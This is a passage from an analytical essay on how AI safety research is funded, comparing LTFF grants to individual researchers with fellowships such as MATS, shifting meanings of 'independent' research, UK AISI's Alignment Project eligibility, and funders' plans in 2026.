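These awards total $14.7 million, and the list may be incomplete. Open Philanthropy therefore spent at least 40% as much on this programme as the LTFF gave away in its whole history. Open Philanthropy recorded every award as a grant to an organization, although part of the money went to individuals as stipends.

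### Between the LTFF and MATS

Some people used an LTFF grant to get into MATS. Jay, a software engineer with three and a half years' experience, received an upskilling grant in 2022 to study alignment for six months. His only background in machine learning was half of an online course. He proposed three amounts, equal to 50%, 75% and 100% of his contractor earnings, and the fund agreed to 75%. It also paid for tutoring and computing.

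Jay had hoped to do about 25 hours of concentrated work a week but worked about 20 hours a week in total. He had planned to focus on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, but switched to transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. He thought the switch helped him get into MATS. Five months after receiving the grant, he had an invitation to spend two months in Berkeley in a stream led by the alignment researcher Owain Evans.

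MATS paid its own stipend, so Jay decided not to count his time there as part of the grant. He planned to make up the missing six to eight weeks afterwards and to return the money if he couldn't. After that, his first choice was a job as a research engineer at an alignment organization or on DeepMind's safety team, and his Plan B was independent research on a further grant. In this case the LTFF and MATS complemented each other, and the upskilling grant led away from solitary work, as Gleave would have hoped.

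In the summer of 2023, many MATS participants asked the LTFF to support research they had begun during the programme. In Linch's appeal, Habryka called these applications "both highly time-sensitive and of higher-than-usual quality". They were urgent partly because a fellow whose stipend has ended may have to take another job before a slow funder replies. The LTFF was also short of cash at the time.

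By 2025, Open Philanthropy was funding MATS to extend fellows' projects. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* (2025) lists $2,321,550 for extensions to projects from a single cohort. If an extension cost $50,000, that would pay for 46 people. MATS already had an extension phase in 2023, but each fellow who got money from MATS had less need to apply to the LTFF. The LTFF could therefore have made fewer grants to individuals even if its managers still thought as highly of them as Habryka had.

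### Screening applicants for a funder

Funders who support a fellowship leave much of the choice of researchers to the people running it. Gooen roughly estimated that a funder would need 1,200 hours to evaluate 120 new researchers separately, but perhaps only 60 hours to evaluate the programme that selects them. Mentors and programme staff still have to assess the 120 people, but the funder no longer needs to employ anyone to do it. Open Philanthropy was short of technical grantmakers, so this was a strong reason for it to support MATS.

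Mentors also have better evidence than grantmakers, because they can see how fellows react when an experiment fails and whether they finish what they start. A mentor who meets a fellow for an hour a week over a 12-week programme spends longer with them than the LTFF typically spent on a whole application. A reference from a trusted mentor could save much of the extra time that Habryka had said was needed to vet a stranger, and applicants could now get such a reference without knowing a fund manager personally.

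Mentors have a stake in the work they judge, however. They may want a project to continue because it is partly theirs, or choose fellows who are useful to their own research. Someone can be an excellent collaborator without being good at choosing problems, the skill an independent researcher most needs. The LTFF's managers seem to have kept this in mind, since a prominent mentor's enthusiasm was not always enough to win a grant.

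Relying on a fellowship also makes a wrong rejection more harmful, in a way that is hard to notice. If five funders mainly support people whom the same programme has selected, one wrong decision can close most of a person's routes into the field. That person could still get a grant after four wrong rejections if the funders evaluated people separately.

### Visitors, shared offices and company fellowships

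Not every host runs a large programme. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that also makes grants, once offered money for independent research to someone who then arranged to spend the grant period at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The visitor stayed for six months, joined the centre's weekly meetings and had a supervisor. The visitor also sent the funder monthly updates, though it did not require them, and went on to a funded doctorate. The arrangement combined a personal grant with the advantages of an institution, and it probably required little from the centre beyond staff time. But it depended on a centre being willing to host someone it did not employ, and the work was on forecasting and emerging technologies, not technical alignment.

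A shared office provides even less supervision. Good Ventures gave $3 million in May 2023 for a coworking space run by Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. Colleagues and chance conversations in an office partly relieve the isolation that worried the LTFF's managers, but a researcher without a salary still needs a grant to live on.

Other fellowships resemble MATS. Open Philanthropy lists $2,344,072 for the 2025 AI fellowships at ERA, an organization in Cambridge that gives fellows mentors and a stipend. AI companies have also begun to run fellowships. Anthropic pays fellows, who are not permanent employees, to do safety research with mentors from its staff. These fellows may get unusually good advice and access to computing, but a company that builds frontier models selects them and helps shape their projects.

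### What "independent" came to mean

In the LTFF's 2020 question session, an independent researcher was someone who worked without an organization. Its sister project, the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, used the word differently. EA Funds launched the ARM Fund in December 2023 for donors who cared about AI safety but not necessarily about effective altruism. The ARM Fund argued for supporting researchers at nonprofits and in academia. Its *The case for independent AI safety funding* counts them as independent because they do not work for the companies that build the most powerful models.

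The ARM Fund worried mainly that companies have commercial reasons to play down risks or to prefer safety measures that also help their business. It also wanted some experts to be free to criticize the companies, and thought outsiders were more likely to study subjects the companies neglected, such as alignment theory and the inner workings of small models. As an example of a narrower approach, it cited a $10 million industry fund that mostly supported tests of whether models had dangerous abilities. Finally, the ARM Fund argued that universities and nonprofits are better at training newcomers.

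Most of the ARM Fund's case also supports funding solitary researchers. A person living on a grant has no employer to offend and can study a small model at home. The argument about training doesn't apply, since someone working alone usually doesn't teach anyone. The fund's case wasn't about whether a researcher should have a host, and the fund didn't say that solitary researchers were worse investments than universities.

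Open Philanthropy used the word "independent" even more loosely. It repeatedly described MATS as an "independent research program", even though every fellow has a mentor and some mentors work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

| Researcher | Works without a host? | Works outside the frontier AI companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Person living on an LTFF grant | Yes | Yes |
| University professor | No | Yes |
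| MATS fellow with a mentor from an AI company | No | Partly |
| Fellow in a company's own programme | No | No |

A funder can therefore announce more money for independent research while giving less to people who work alone. OpenAI's 2026 grant to the Alignment Project is an example. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created this fund to pay for alignment research around the world. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced that it was committing $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the fund, which exceeds £27 million in total. Typical projects receive between £50,000 and £1 million.

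OpenAI argued that companies have an advantage in research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, but not in many other kinds. It wanted outside teams to test different assumptions and pursue theoretical ideas, in case today's main methods stop working. The subjects it mentioned included computational complexity, game theory and cryptography, which are closer to the mathematical projects that Zhu supported in 2019 than to the experiments Open Philanthropy favoured in its 2025 call. OpenAI also said that its money would not influence the selection of projects. This answers part of the ARM Fund's concern about incentives, although research that needs a company's money every year would still be less independent.

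### Whether unaffiliated people could apply

The Alignment Project's documents for its 2025 round are not entirely clear about whether people without an institution could apply. UK AISI invited researchers at any "university, start-up, non-profit or independent team worldwide", subject to checks. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists "independent researcher" as an example of an applicant's organizational status, alongside academic teams and start-ups. On their own, these passages suggest that a person working alone was eligible.

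Other official wording is more restrictive. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* defines eligibility by type of institution. An academic institution, for instance, must be able to receive money from its own country's research funding agency. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* deals with "individuals affiliated with eligible organisations", which suggests that affiliation matters. The grant-listing website fundsforNGOs told its readers that applicants had to represent a registered legal entity, and that the person named in the application needed authority to apply on its behalf. The website is a secondary source, but its description fits the official definitions.

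An unaffiliated person therefore probably could not apply as a private individual. They would have needed a host or a legal entity, perhaps a small company of their own. "Independent team" most likely meant new groups outside universities.

The payment terms would have been difficult for an independent researcher anyway. UK AISI planned to pay monthly in arrears, after grantees had reported on agreed milestones, and to pay in advance only in exceptional cases. A researcher living on the grant would have to use savings until the money arrived, whereas a university can cover a salary for a month or two. OpenAI's contribution went to projects that had already passed expert review in the current round, so it did not create another chance to apply.

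### Testing Gleave's forecast

In the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) session of December 2020, Gleave expected the share of the fund's grants going to individuals to fall once organizations were growing faster than the supply of capable people. The LTFF's public data cannot be used to calculate what share of its grants and money went to people without a host in each year to 2025, which would be the obvious test of this prediction.

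A database entry often doesn't show whether the researcher had a supervisor or an office. A grant to a named person may pay for a doctorate, as Elders's did, and a grant to an organization may support only one researcher. The grant descriptions settle some cases, but many others require guesswork.

The missing grants cause a second difficulty. Bergal and colleagues disclosed that 52 of the fund's 327 grants in the sixteen months from January 2022 went to people who wanted no public report. Even if the other 275 could be classified perfectly, and 165 of them (60%) had gone to unaffiliated individuals, the true share for all 327 could be anywhere from 50% to 66%, depending on how many of the hidden grants had too. A fall from 62% to 54% between two such periods could therefore be real or come entirely from who chose privacy. The range is narrower for the next eleven months, but it is harder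 to check whether the anonymous grantees listed by Zhang and colleagues had hosts.

The reports of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) do not match calendar years. The fund reported $394,200 for 12 grantees in September 2020, and its May 2021 round was more than four times as large. Even these early rounds are hard to compare, because a few big grants could change the proportions. Gleave's deadline was the end of 2027, but the LTFF closed in August 2026, so nobody will be able to finish the test with its grants.

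The growth of MATS provides a limited test of Gleave's explanation, separate from his prediction about the grants. MATS had 60 scholars in the summer of 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, and about 120 places per cohort in 2026. Its cohorts therefore grew by 26% a year, near the top of his range of 10 to 30% for an organization. MATS also moved from two cohorts a year to three. If the cohorts within each year were the same size, its yearly capacity tripled in three years, growing by 44% a year. A programme that borrows mentors from many organizations seems able to grow faster than he expected of a single research group.

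But the researchers MATS trains then need jobs. Its growth helps newcomers find mentors, and it also increases competition for permanent posts unless organizations grow just as quickly. In August 2026, EA Funds wrote that the field had plenty of fellowships, courses and upskilling grants but too few organizations. This is some evidence that Gleave's turning point had not arrived by then, although EA Funds was raising money for new organizations at the time and was thinking mainly about how the field could spend a coming increase in donations. Organizations may also have begun to grow faster but not yet caught up.

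### Arguments against relying on hosts

The most serious objection is that fellowships limit the choice of research. A fellow needs a mentor who wants to supervise the project, and mentors tend to take on work close to their own. Someone whose approach no established researcher likes may be wrong, or may be the kind of person hits-based funders exist to support. Habryka could recommend Kosoy's grant in 2020 despite her referees' mixed views of her agenda because he didn't need any of them to supervise her.

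MATS can answer that its mentors, who number about a hundred, represent many approaches. They have come from companies, government and nonprofits, and the program's subjects have ranged from model internals to policy. MATS's *Autumn 2026* again describes projects that fellows and mentors develop together, with the fellow becoming more independent over time. This is a good answer for most newcomers, who rarely arrive with a research agenda worth protecting. It is less convincing for a researcher like Kosoy, who would need a mentor's acceptance before gaining any of that independence.

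A fellow may also come to depend on one mentor, who helps choose the project, probably influences the decision about an extension and later writes references. If the mentor works for an AI company, a fellow who hopes for a job there may hesitate to criticize it. The ARM Fund had the same fear about research inside the companies. Fellows can have more than one mentor, and MATS also assigns each a research manager, so they have someone else to turn to.

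Independent researchers have this problem too. Wentworth needed good opinions from Hubinger's colleagues at MIRI, and Zhu's grantees in 2019 relied heavily on Zhu. A researcher with a personal grant depends on a few referees and fund managers at each renewal, and may get much less advice from them than a fellow gets from a mentor. Between renewals, though, the solo researcher can change direction without asking anyone.

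In the summer of 2023, 461 people applied to MATS for 60 places, enough for about 13% of them. Doubling the cohort would raise this to 26% if the number of applicants stayed the same, but it probably has not. A fellowship that turns away most applicants must reject many people who could do the work, even if its staff choose well. Linsefors had made the same point about entry-level jobs in 2020.

MATS said that expanding capacity was one reason for running three cohorts a year from 2026. It pays for travel, and some fellows in the summer cohort could work remotely if their mentors agreed. But ten or twelve weeks of full-time work, often in another country, is still difficult for someone with children or a job they can't leave. The LTFF could pay people to work from where they already lived. It could also support someone like the researcher in its November 2024 examples who wanted $6,000 to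 work at weekends.

The case for keeping some individual grants is much stronger than the case for making them the usual route into the field. A funder could believe that nine in ten newcomers would do better with a mentor and still want an open application for the rest, as long as it accepts that most applicants won't be in that group.

### Funders' plans in 2026

In the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement, Parikh, writing for himself, said that few others had funded AI safety when the fund began in 2017, but that other grantmakers had since set up large programmes for technical research and career changes. He and his colleagues also had other work they considered more valuable. The people who ran the fund did not cite disappointment with independent researchers as a reason for closing it.

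Parikh particularly wanted to preserve the LTFF's role as a well-known place where individuals could apply at any time without an introduction. The fund planned to give a quarter of its remaining money, about $900,000, to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists typical grants as $10,000 to $150,000 and still includes individuals among eligible applicants.

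The new fund has different aims, though. EA Funds wrote that "what's scarce is organizations" and hoped that small, early grants would persuade more people to found them. It said that a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens, and warned that people who could not get money in time might choose a doctorate or a safer job instead. Gleave had recommended doctorates to most newcomers in 2020, so he would often have welcomed an outcome that the new fund considered a loss.

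EA Funds also defended open applications. Many funders decide what should exist and then look for someone to build it, but an open fund can find projects that nobody had thought to request. EA Funds expected a meaningful share of its best grants to come from open applications. Habryka had earlier argued that the field needed many people exploring in different directions, and EA Funds now applied a similar argument to founders as well as researchers.

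Most of the LTFF's remaining $2.8 million was to go through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka had just started. Evaluators rank projects by priority, and each funder decides which evaluators to trust and how much. The first round was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million from several donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, and individuals could receive grants. Because a funder can give most weight to one evaluator, a researcher may still get money when the other evaluators are unconvinced, much as an enthusiastic minority could get a grant approved under the LTFF's scoring system in 2020.

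MATS says it also introduced a track for founders and field-builders in its autumn 2026 cohort. Fellows on this track would spend ten weeks preparing for the kind of work that EA Funds thought was in short supply.
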